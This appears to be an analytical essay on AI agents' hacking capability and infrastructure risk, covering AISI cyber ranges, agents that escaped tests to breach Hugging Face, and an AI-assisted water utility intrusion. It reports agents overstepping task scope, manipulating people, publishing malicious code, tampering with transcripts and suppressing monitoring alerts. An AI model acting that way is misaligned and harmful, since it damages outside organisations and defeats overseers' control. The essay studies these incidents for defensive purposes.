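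In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said AISI had moved from capture-the-flag challenges to ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models. A challenge mostly tests one skill, whereas a range, according to *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), requires an agent to combine many skills across connected machines. Two of the models in that benchmark, alias1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each succeeded in half of its range exercises.

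When a test's designers know a route to the objective, they can divide it into steps and count how many the agent completes, so a failed attempt still provides information. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) notes that many existing tests use small networks and fixed attack paths. If a test counts steps along a fixed path, an agent that finds another route may get no credit for the steps it skips.

### Drawing the network as a graph

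An *attack graph* is a map of the ways an attacker could move through a network. Each system is a node, and each possible move from one system to another is a link. In a small invented network, the links might be:

- Start → A and Start → B
- A → C and A → E
- B → C and B → D
- C → X
- D → Y

If the objective is X, the agent can go through A and C or through B and C. C is then the most important system after X itself, because every route passes through it. If the objective is Y, C is useless and the only route goes through B and D. E leads to neither objective. B may contain nothing of value, but the agent can reach either objective through it.

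The graph also affects the chance of success. Suppose every move works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent's chance of reaching Y is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. It has two ways to reach C, each with an 81% chance, so it gets there by at least one of them about 96% of the time. Its chance of reaching X is therefore about 87%, even though X and Y are both three moves away.

An agent in a range starts without this map and has to discover the links as it goes. A credential it finds on one machine can open a link to another. Much of the work is therefore a search for information, even when the objective is to control a machine.

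### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company in 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

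Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. Its lower success rate on the range fits the idea that completing many steps in sequence is harder than completing them separately. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an agent would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability could double the number of complete attacks.

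A newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as often, in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology (OT), in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version failed because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack OT.

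Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. They were small, nobody was defending them, and the agents began with access that a real attacker would first have to get. The agents also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore said in April that it couldn't be sure Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

Other models soon caught up. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones. Open-weight models were about seven months behind the leaders on this range, but some were much cheaper to run. An attempt of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

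### Zero Energy

AISI then built several harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). Despite its name, it does not model a power company. The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that guards individual machines against attack.

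AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for agents to find, but its designers did not deliberately build one into Zero Energy. They spent five months building and securing the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can discover and use an attack path by itself in such a network.

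Each agent started on a machine that could reach the network but had no account on the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research section by obtaining a particular administrator's credential. AISI told it nothing else about how to proceed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models reached the objective in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the numbers of runs.

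| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, 32 steps) | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control, 7 steps) | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (research company, no planned route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
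| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be luck. A model that solved it three times in four on average would have about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. GPT-6 Astra's record is slightly less certain because it excludes runs that did not finish.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

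AISI saw the agents apply known tools, but also form hypotheses about the systems in their way, test those hypotheses by experiment, and build or repair tools of their own. It had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### How far the conditions helped

AISI ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. They are more relevant to agents used inside an AI company, since those agents may also run without the safeguards, as the July agents did.

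A network setup error also gave the agents more access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The range was therefore a better test of how agents move within a network than of how they get in from outside.

The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. In a real company, somebody might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of experiments and cut off its access, as Hugging Face eventually did in July. AISI had also turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

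Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how much the missing defenders matter. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were almost equal at evasion, with 52% and 51%. Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol always failed. If evasion here means avoiding detection, much of Astra's advantage could disappear in a network that defenders are monitoring.

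In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because the two testers may define "hardened" differently. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems if somebody used it to attack them.

Zero Energy also differs from most companies' networks in ways that could make it easier or harder for agents to get through. It is small, has no real users or old equipment, and doesn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on to manage logins. A real network has more systems to search, but probably also more forgotten accounts and out-of-date machines.

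AISI notes that a bigger budget, human guidance or better *scaffolding*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, could improve the agents' results. Scaffolding can make a large difference. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, September 2026) describes an experiment in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished at first, but cheap scaffolding then closed the gap between it and the other models. A model that fails a range with simple tools might therefore pass it with better ones.

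AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, which it measures by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI cautions that these results do not show how the same skills would work against defended, real-world systems.

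### Routes nobody planned

A test range with a fixed path can show that an agent follows the kinds of links its designers already know about, but a real network also contains links its owner doesn't know about. To test whether models could help find these, AISI staff ran a two-week project in which they used several leading models to search a trial version of AISI's own research platform for configuration mistakes. The models helped find several problems, including one AISI hadn't known about that could have let an attacker impersonate other users.

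Agents in this project and on Zero Energy were meant to find an unplanned route. In July, during another AISI test, agents approached real people while looking for a route through the outside world. Based on the figures in AISI's incident report, Mythos 5 appears to have taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

These rates are hard to generalise from because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used these accounts. Most of the recorded actions also came from one long effort by a single agent.

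None of these agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. They used an internet connection that AISI had opened on purpose, and AISI had not told them to avoid manipulating people. In the attack graph, this connection linked the range to a vast number of outside systems and people, so AISI could no longer list the possible routes. Any outsider who might have helped an agent solve the range became a possible stepping stone.

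In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on the role of the models' alignment, including their failure to respect limits. By then, AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed the design of the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Stronger models have not clearly stopped going outside the scope of their tasks. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that independent testers caught GPT-6 Astra doing so, although OpenAI describes the model as good at respecting task boundaries.

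There is less evidence about how agents treat systems in a range that are irrelevant to the objective. AISI says agents often explore a test environment to see what they can reach, but its main measures are steps, solved runs, time and cost. These don't show how much work an agent spent on dead ends like E in the invented network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost three times as long as its fastest. The agent may have spent some of the extra time on systems that led nowhere, but slow experiments on the right systems would also lengthen a run.

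A detour in a simulated network sets an agent back only a little, but in a real network, checking whether a system is relevant could harm its owner even if it isn't. A test that measures only progress towards the objective doesn't count that harm.

### Finding a route is not choosing a victim

On all three of AISI's ranges, the testers assigned the objective and permitted the attack. The agents had to choose intermediate targets, but they did not have to decide which organisation to attack or whether to attack at all.

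In the earlier inequality, q is the chance that a system holds the item, b is the weight the agent gives to staying in scope, and c is the resources an attempt uses. On a test range, q is close to 1 because the testers have told the agent where its objective is, and b is irrelevant because attacking the simulated network is the task. The results provide information about s and, through the time taken, about c.

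Even for s, a range measures how often agents succeed, while the inequality depends on how often they expect to succeed. An agent that overestimates its skill would try more systems than its range results justify, and one that underestimates its skill might leave alone a system it could easily enter.

A model's skill at finding routes can also differ from its willingness to attack outsiders. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but copies of it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They worked with hundreds of other agents, so not every copy had to find the way in. A model could also solve every range it was assigned and still refuse to enter an outsider's system.

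Higher skill still matters for target choice. An agent with a larger s has more systems worth trying, and a longer route is less of an obstacle to it. If GPT-6.2 Astra cared as little about scope as the July agents did, it might be able to reach well-defended holders that would have stopped those agents. But range results can't show whether it cares that little about scope.

### What a test of target choice would need

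To measure target choice, testers would have to give an agent an ordinary task that requires an item it doesn't have, without asking it to hack anything. The simulated world would contain several organisations that might have the item. The testers could then change one feature at a time and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

| What the testers vary | What they keep the same | What a change in behaviour would suggest |
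|---|---|---|
| Which organisation seems to hold the item | Each organisation's defences and name | The agent follows the information, not the easiest way in |
| How sensitive the holder is, such as a hospital or a hobby forum | The item, the defences and the clues | The agent gives weight to the harm it might do |
| Whether a permitted route exists, such as a public copy or an owner who answers requests | The holder and its defences | The agent breaks in mainly when it has no legitimate option |

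Testers need to set the item's actual location separately from the location the clues point to, because an agent acts on where it believes the item is. If the clues point to one organisation but the item is in another, an agent that chooses by expected location should go to the first, while one that enters whatever is open should go to the less protected of the two. In many of the real intrusions during tests, a similar name or a weak password led the agent to its victim, so testers would also have to keep those features equal across the organisations.

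Testers who vary the sensitivity of the organisation holding the information would also have to vary how easily the agent can recognise that organisation, since a hospital's file server may look like any other from the inside. If agents avoid a hospital out of concern for patients, but only when its name is on the front page, that concern wouldn't protect a supplier whose systems the hospital depends on.

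A permitted route might be to find the item in a public archive, ask the owner and wait for a reply, or report that the task cannot be finished. The agent's behavior may depend on which of these is available. It might use a public copy if one exists, but break in if the only alternative is to report failure.

Anthropic's imitation of the Hugging Face attack measured whether agents would attack. It did not measure which organisation they would choose, because only one held the flag, or how a permitted route to the flag would affect them, because there was none.

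Any such test has to account for models suspecting that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined after the July incident. The two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of better training or because the models recognised an evaluation. In a test of target choice, a model that notices the simulation might spare a simulated hospital because it expects testers to be watching, or attack it because it thinks the patients aren't real.

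Rare behaviour would also take many runs to detect. If an agent attacked an unrelated organisation once in 1,000 runs, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $500,000, and each change to a feature in the table would require another set. Testers could spend far less by stopping each run when the agent first tries to enter a system outside its scope, because that attempt would already show which target it had chosen.

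## Could a water, power or health system become a target this way?

No public report describes an agent interrupting a water, power or health service while it looked for information for an unrelated task. Several of the organisations that agents have entered remain unnamed, so an infrastructure operator could be among them. An agent would have to get through four steps to disrupt a service this way, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

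| Link | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives scope little weight | Strong for tests with reduced safeguards | Rates in everyday use, and whether agents hold back more when lives are at stake |
| It believes an infrastructure operator holds the item or lies on the way to it | Weak, with no disclosed case | Any measure of how often a search leads to an operator |
| It gets in | Good for office IT, thinner for OT | An agent reaching a defended operator's OT without a person directing it |
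| The intrusion disrupts a service | Strong for human intruders | A physical service that stopped because of an agent nobody had sent |

The chance that an agent run disrupts a service is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in 1,000 would leave its scope to get something it needed, that one in 1,000 of those would target an infrastructure operator, that half of those would get in, and that one intrusion in ten would disrupt a service. The chance would then be one in 20 million per run, so 100 million runs would produce about five disruptions. If only one in a million of the runs that left their scope targeted an operator, the same 100 million runs would have about a 1-in-200 chance of producing any disruption.

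Totals of that size are realistic, since Anthropic alone searched about 481 million transcripts after its incidents. But nobody has published an estimate for the second link, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Trespass and damage

The July agents are the best evidence for the first link. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called Hugging Face an "external service unrelated" to its task and the attack "arguably unauthorized", but still aimed to get the solution. Another agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", meaning harm to Hugging Face's servers, and paused. A fellow agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

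It is unknown whether these agents would have treated a water company the same way. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or whether they used the message board to attack anyone else. An agent like the one that refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines might refuse to shut down a pump but still read files on the computer beside it, and reading files is enough to satisfy the first link.

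### Why would a search lead to a utility?

The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of how strong the agent's suspicion would have to be. In the first example, the expected gain is 40q, where q is the agent's estimate of the chance that the system holds the item. With a cost of 1 and no concern for scope, the agent tries any system with q above 2.5%. If better hacking skills raise its chance of getting in from 50% to 90%, the threshold falls to about 1.4%. If instead ten agents can share the result, the threshold falls to 0.25%.

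More capable agents and larger groups of agents therefore have more organisations worth trying, including some only loosely connected to the task. Most utilities would probably still not be worth trying for most tasks, and an agent would normally start with places more likely to have the information it needs.

An agent's suspicion that a system holds relevant information doesn't have to be reasonable. Some of the July agents thought Hugging Face might be running the programs they were supposed to attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why, or whether the agents had good reason to think so. An operator therefore can't rule out becoming a target just by checking that it holds nothing relevant.

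An agent might also enter a utility while exploring which systems a supplier's credential gives access to. OpenAI reports that an agent obtained one credential for a Hugging Face access tool, then listed about 54 destinations it might reach with that credential. The agent could not yet have known which of them mattered. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) describes a similar route into government. Leslie Nielsen of Mimecast, an email security company, points out that contractors may keep their government and commercial systems separate while the same employees use both.

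The second link holds most easily when the agent already works for the operator. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggested to Nextgov/FCW that a federal incident could start with authorised security testing in which an agent strays into a neighbouring system. That agent wouldn't need to infer which outside organisation has the item, because it would encounter the operator's systems first.

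### The Monterrey water utility

The closest public case of an AI model picking out a water system involved a human intruder. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government organisations and the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Gambit Security, a security company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artifacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

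A person directed the campaign. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from a single operator and 5,317 commands that the AI ran in response, over 34 sessions. At almost five commands per prompt, the models did much of the technical work, but the operator kept giving them instructions. According to a report reproduced in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts involved.

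The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude map it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between OT and office IT and lets staff monitor and control equipment. As far as the recovered material shows, the attacker had not previously aimed to reach OT and had told Claude nothing about it. Claude recognized what the gateway was and judged it strategically significant. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds that Claude recommended it as a priority target because of its relevance to critical national infrastructure.

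A single password protected the gateway's login page. Claude ran two rounds of automated password guessing, and both failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone had entered the utility's OT.

Dragos was struck mainly by how quickly Claude recognised the gateway. It did so within hours of the attacker entering the office network, which would normally take a person considerably longer. In its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos argues that this matters because far more attackers know office IT than OT, and a model can now point attackers who know IT towards OT.

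But Dragos also cautions that the models provided no new OT-specific capability and relied on publicly known techniques. It had not seen real attackers use autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure. Dragos sells software that monitors OT networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising operators that they need such monitoring. Its caution about the threat is easier to trust because it doesn't serve that interest.

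In Monterrey, a person had already decided to attack the utility, and Claude singled out the gateway because it was critical, so this is not a case of an agent choosing a victim by where information sits. In the inequality, a victim's importance is a possible deterrent, but in Monterrey the gateway's importance made it a more attractive target.

The case helps answer the earlier question of whether an agent would realise that it had reached a critical system. Claude realised this from inside an ordinary office network, without a hint. A careful agent could use the same ability to keep away from such systems, but a less careful one might have learned from texts about hacking that they are valuable targets, and be drawn to one that its task doesn't require. No published test shows which is more likely.

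### Getting in

People have needed little sophistication to get into water and power systems. In the summer of 2026, hackers changed the water pressure in some US towns, and officials advised boiling water as a precaution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, prompting a four-day shutdown that did not affect the wider power supply.

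On August 17, CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, found no evidence that the attackers had used AI in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small local systems whose controllers could be reached from the internet and had default or weak passwords. By August 25, according to Sabin, US officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that was key to the attacks. Experts told her that AI was reducing the time and knowledge needed to exploit old weaknesses but was not fundamentally changing how attackers get in.

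An early July campaign relied more heavily on agents. CBINEWS, repeating other outlets' reports, says attackers used up to eight cooperating agents to break into a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies, where the agents stole data and credentials. If the account is right, agents can already break into energy companies when people direct them to. The account doesn't establish that they reached equipment that generates or distributes power.

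Much of the evidence on OT itself comes from tests, such as AISI's industrial control range and one run by the security company Frenos. In the Frenos test, ten models planned attacks on industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models made 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan. Three of the ten succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best US open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

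Frenos gave the models information about their potential targets and asked them for plans, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could carry out its plan against real equipment and the people running it. Because Frenos did not name the models, readers also can't tell whether the best three resemble the agents that broke out of tests.

### How an office intrusion can stop a physical service

An intruder can stop a physical process without reaching the OT that controls it. On April 29, 2021, the criminal group DarkSide entered the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group got in through an old remote-access account that should no longer have worked. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) notes that the account's password was in a collection of leaked passwords. Over the next nine days, the group copied 100 gigabytes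 of data and encrypted some of the company's systems.

Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, a Colonial employee found a ransom note on an office computer. The supervisor in the control centre ordered a halt, and by 6:10 a.m. the staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, told the US Senate that at the time of the shutdown the company did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and wanted to keep it out of the OT network (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). The lines returned to service on the evening of May 12, after panic buying and fuel shortages.

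According to BTW Media, US authorities said at the time that they had no indication the attack had directly affected Colonial's operational technology (OT). The company also ran the pipeline for weeks without some of its office systems. Bloomberg Law's *Colonial CEO Defends Hack Response and Offers Lessons Learned* reports that in June the company was still restoring seven financial systems. The immediate cause of the shutdown was therefore a precautionary decision by Colonial's own staff, who could not rule out something worse.

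An agent looking for a file could leave an operator's staff with the same uncertainty. They would see an intruder in the office network but couldn't tell that it wasn't targeting the equipment. The lack of a ransom demand might make them more suspicious, since spies and saboteurs don't usually send one.

Unlike DarkSide, which encrypted systems and announced itself, an agent that only copies files might go unnoticed, and then nobody would order a shutdown. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them. Hospitals may be less protected than a pipeline company in one respect, because their staff use ordinary IT to treat patients as well as to run the business.

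Agents can also break things by accident, as they did in the July 4 outage at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents apparently crashed their own machines or lost the ability to run commands while trying to tamper with their transcripts later that month. In a test, the agent only loses its score, but a similar crash on a computer that controls pumps could stop the pumps. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt them.

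An agent may also make it easier for somebody else to attack a system. In July, agents placed Hugging Face production credentials in public storage for other agents to download and decrypt. According to OpenAI, other agents set up connections on July 19 that could have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet. The agents acted for their own purposes, but a hostile group that found such an opening at a utility could use it for sabotage. Neither company has reported that anyone used the openings for sabotage in July.

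### What experts expect

After the July attack, Nextgov/FCW asked former officials and security specialists whether an agent could end up in US government systems the same way. Ellen Boehm, an executive at Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing digital identities, called a comparable incident "pretty likely" and put the odds at "seven out of 10". The article gives no time period or method for her estimate. A 70% chance over ten years would be only about 11% a year if the risk stayed constant. Boehm was talking about a breach, and most breaches don't interrupt a public service.

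Nielsen expects it to happen too, because some federal networks are so large and old that they contain forgotten weaknesses. Michael Leland of Island, which sells a web browser for businesses, considers civilian agencies with weaker defences "very much at risk".

Others emphasised that the techniques were familiar. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress thinks such a breach would unfold much like one by a human attacker or a script. David Weston of Microsoft said the response still comes down to basic security practices. These views are compatible with a high estimate, since attacks that use old techniques can still become more common if agents carry them out faster and more cheaply. Nielsen, who describes an agent as "just a fast hacker", also gives a high estimate.

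He also said that agents will do "what you've told them to do", which describes the July attack poorly. Comparing an agent to a fast human hacker explains well how it gets in, but doesn't help operators predict whether an agent will target their system.

Nearly everyone the article names has a commercial interest. Most work for companies that sell security products, one runs a fund that invests in such companies, and Paul Nakasone, the retired general who called the attack "an inflection point", sits on OpenAI's board. These interests don't always favour alarm, since a company that sells conventional defences also benefits from the view that they still work.

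Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* likewise relies mostly on people in the industry. It warns that utilities and hospitals could face greater risk, but its sources mainly expect criminals and governments to copy what the agents did. Brett Leatherman of the FBI, who has no product to sell, told reporters that his team worries about attacks on water plants and power grids, but he too meant deliberate attackers. These forecasts are better supported than Boehm's because people are already attacking utilities, but they shouldn't count as evidence that an agent would attack one by accident.

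### Are software repositories and data hosts critical infrastructure?

So far, agents have had much clearer reasons to target services that software developers share than to target water, power or health systems. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* describes OpenAI's package repository as the first escape path in July and Hugging Face as the downstream target. Both have many links in an attack graph, and Hugging Face also stores things that are useful to agents.

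The law judges whether a service is critical by what would happen if it failed. By that test, the July 4 outage is only weak evidence that such services are critical. OpenAI paused some evaluations but reported no effect on its customers. The outage affected one company's private copy, and the loss of a large public host would affect far more people. Even then, already installed software would mostly keep running, so a short outage would delay developers more than it would endanger the public.

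The risk of corrupted software is a stronger reason to treat these hosts as critical. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 outside systems even though it was new and had no established users. If an agent altered a package that thousands of organisations already depend on, the change could reach a water company through a routine update, even if the agent had no information about the company and no reason to target it.

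The US counts information technology as a critical sector, and a public repository may fall within it even if no one has shown that the repository's own failure would be "debilitating". Some repositories probably do serve as infrastructure for the organisations that build software from them. A utility may depend on one without knowing it, because the suppliers that write its software use the repository.

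## What should infrastructure operators, AI developers and governments change?

Developers have the most influence over whether agents stay within their assigned scope, while operators have the most over whether an intruder gets in and how much it can disrupt. An agent's beliefs are harder for anyone to control.

### What should operators protect first?

Operators usually decide what to protect by asking what would happen if a system failed and who would want to attack it. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice to water utilities, cites attackers' growing interest in operational technology (OT) as the reason to act.

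Ranking systems by consequence works fairly well against agents because it doesn't require guessing a motive. It correctly puts a pump controller above an archive of old projects. But an agent looking for a document may go to the archive first. If the archive contains a working password for the controller, the operator has left a route to its most important equipment almost unguarded. To avoid this, the operator has to trace what each minor system connects to and protect some of them better than their own importance would justify.

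Ranking by motive can fail more badly, because an AI agent can target a system without being hostile to anyone. Operators should still consider motive, since it helps predict human attackers, who remain the main danger to utilities. But they shouldn't leave a system unsecured just because no one seems likely to attack it.

Operators could also ask what they hold or can access that an AI agent might need for someone else's task. They could use the answer to decide which systems need more protection, but it will never be complete, so it would be a poor reason to remove protection from any system.

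### Measures that help whatever the motive

Keeping less data limits what an intruder can take. It also gives an agent less reason to target the operator, but only if the agent can tell that the data is gone, since an agent acts on what it infers. Publishing harmless information may work better. If the museum in the earlier example put the date of the poet's wedding in its public catalogue, an agent looking for the date would have no need to break in for the letters.

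Adopting AI can undermine an operator's efforts to hold less data, because training may involve gathering operational data in one place. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA and its partners, warns that attackers could use this collected data to plan more precise damage.

Withdrawing exposed credentials makes an operator harder to break into and less useful as a route to other targets. The July agents and Colonial Pipeline's intruders both used credentials that their owners should have withdrawn. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job is done. A leaked credential is then probably useless by the time an agent finds it. Neither measure protects against unknown software flaws, which the July agents also used.

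Separating IT from OT limits the disruption an intruder can cause. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out without allowing a permanent connection back in. An agent in the IT network can read the exported data but has no permanent connection to the equipment. If the exported data includes the information the agent needs, it also has no reason to search the OT network.

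Colonial's fuel stopped moving despite the separation between its office and operational technology (OT) networks, because staff couldn't tell how far the intruder had got. Monitoring inside the OT network can show whether anyone has crossed from the office side, so staff can decide whether to keep the service running or stop it safely. CISA and its partners advise operators using AI in OT to define a known safe state for their equipment, watch for departures from it, and log the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of staff and other machines.

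Monitoring requires staff who can respond to alerts, and small utilities may not have them. Most of the US water suppliers that hackers attacked in the summer were small. Utilities like these would probably benefit more from replacing weak passwords and taking controllers off the internet than from a monitoring system that nobody has time to watch.

### What the official guidance covers

Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), which covers AI that operators install themselves. The agencies want operators to test such systems away from live equipment, keep a person involved in important decisions, and be able to return to manual control or ordinary automation. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

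The agencies list ten kinds of risk, including attackers manipulating the AI, models becoming less accurate over time, and staff losing the skills to run equipment by hand. They also expect AI-enabled attacks on IT and OT to increase. They do not describe an outside agent that attacks an operator without any human attacker behind it.

The 2026 guidance on agentic AI, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published before the July attack, comes closer. The agencies warn that an agent may reach its goal through a loophole. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated and may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective.

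None of these examples requires a human attacker, but in each one the agent works for the organisation it harms. The agencies use "rogue agents" to mean agents that somebody has compromised. A utility that followed both documents would be prepared for its own agent misbehaving and for a criminal attacking with AI, but not for someone else's agent looking for a file.

The missing scenario changes the technical defences very little, since the same measures stop both criminals and stray agents, but it matters more for incident response. Asking a criminal to stop usually won't work, but a developer can shut down a stray agent if the victim can find out whose it is. Hugging Face at first could not identify the owner of the agent that broke in. Response plans could include security contacts at the main AI developers and a fast way to send them evidence.

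The guidance on an organisation's own agents is still useful, because an agent's search for information leads most easily to an operator when the agent already works there. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend explicit rules about what agents must not do, and human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network. An agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.

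### OpenAI's plan

In August, OpenAI published its plan for stronger isolation, better monitoring, alignment training and a clearer response to incidents. By then it had stopped training and running the research model responsible for most of the attack.

For isolation, OpenAI now assumes that any one machine or service may fail, so it wants several independent barriers around each. High-risk agents are to have no internet connection, either directly or through another system. This addresses the main weakness in July, which was the way out through the package repository.

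OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions to research and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

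A lack of alerts may have contributed, but it was not the only problem. Around late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. A month later, staff let the June test continue despite an alert. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The new pausing rule is therefore at least as important as better detection, because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

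Monitoring may also become less reliable. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's plan partly allows for such failures by keeping its barriers independent of one another.

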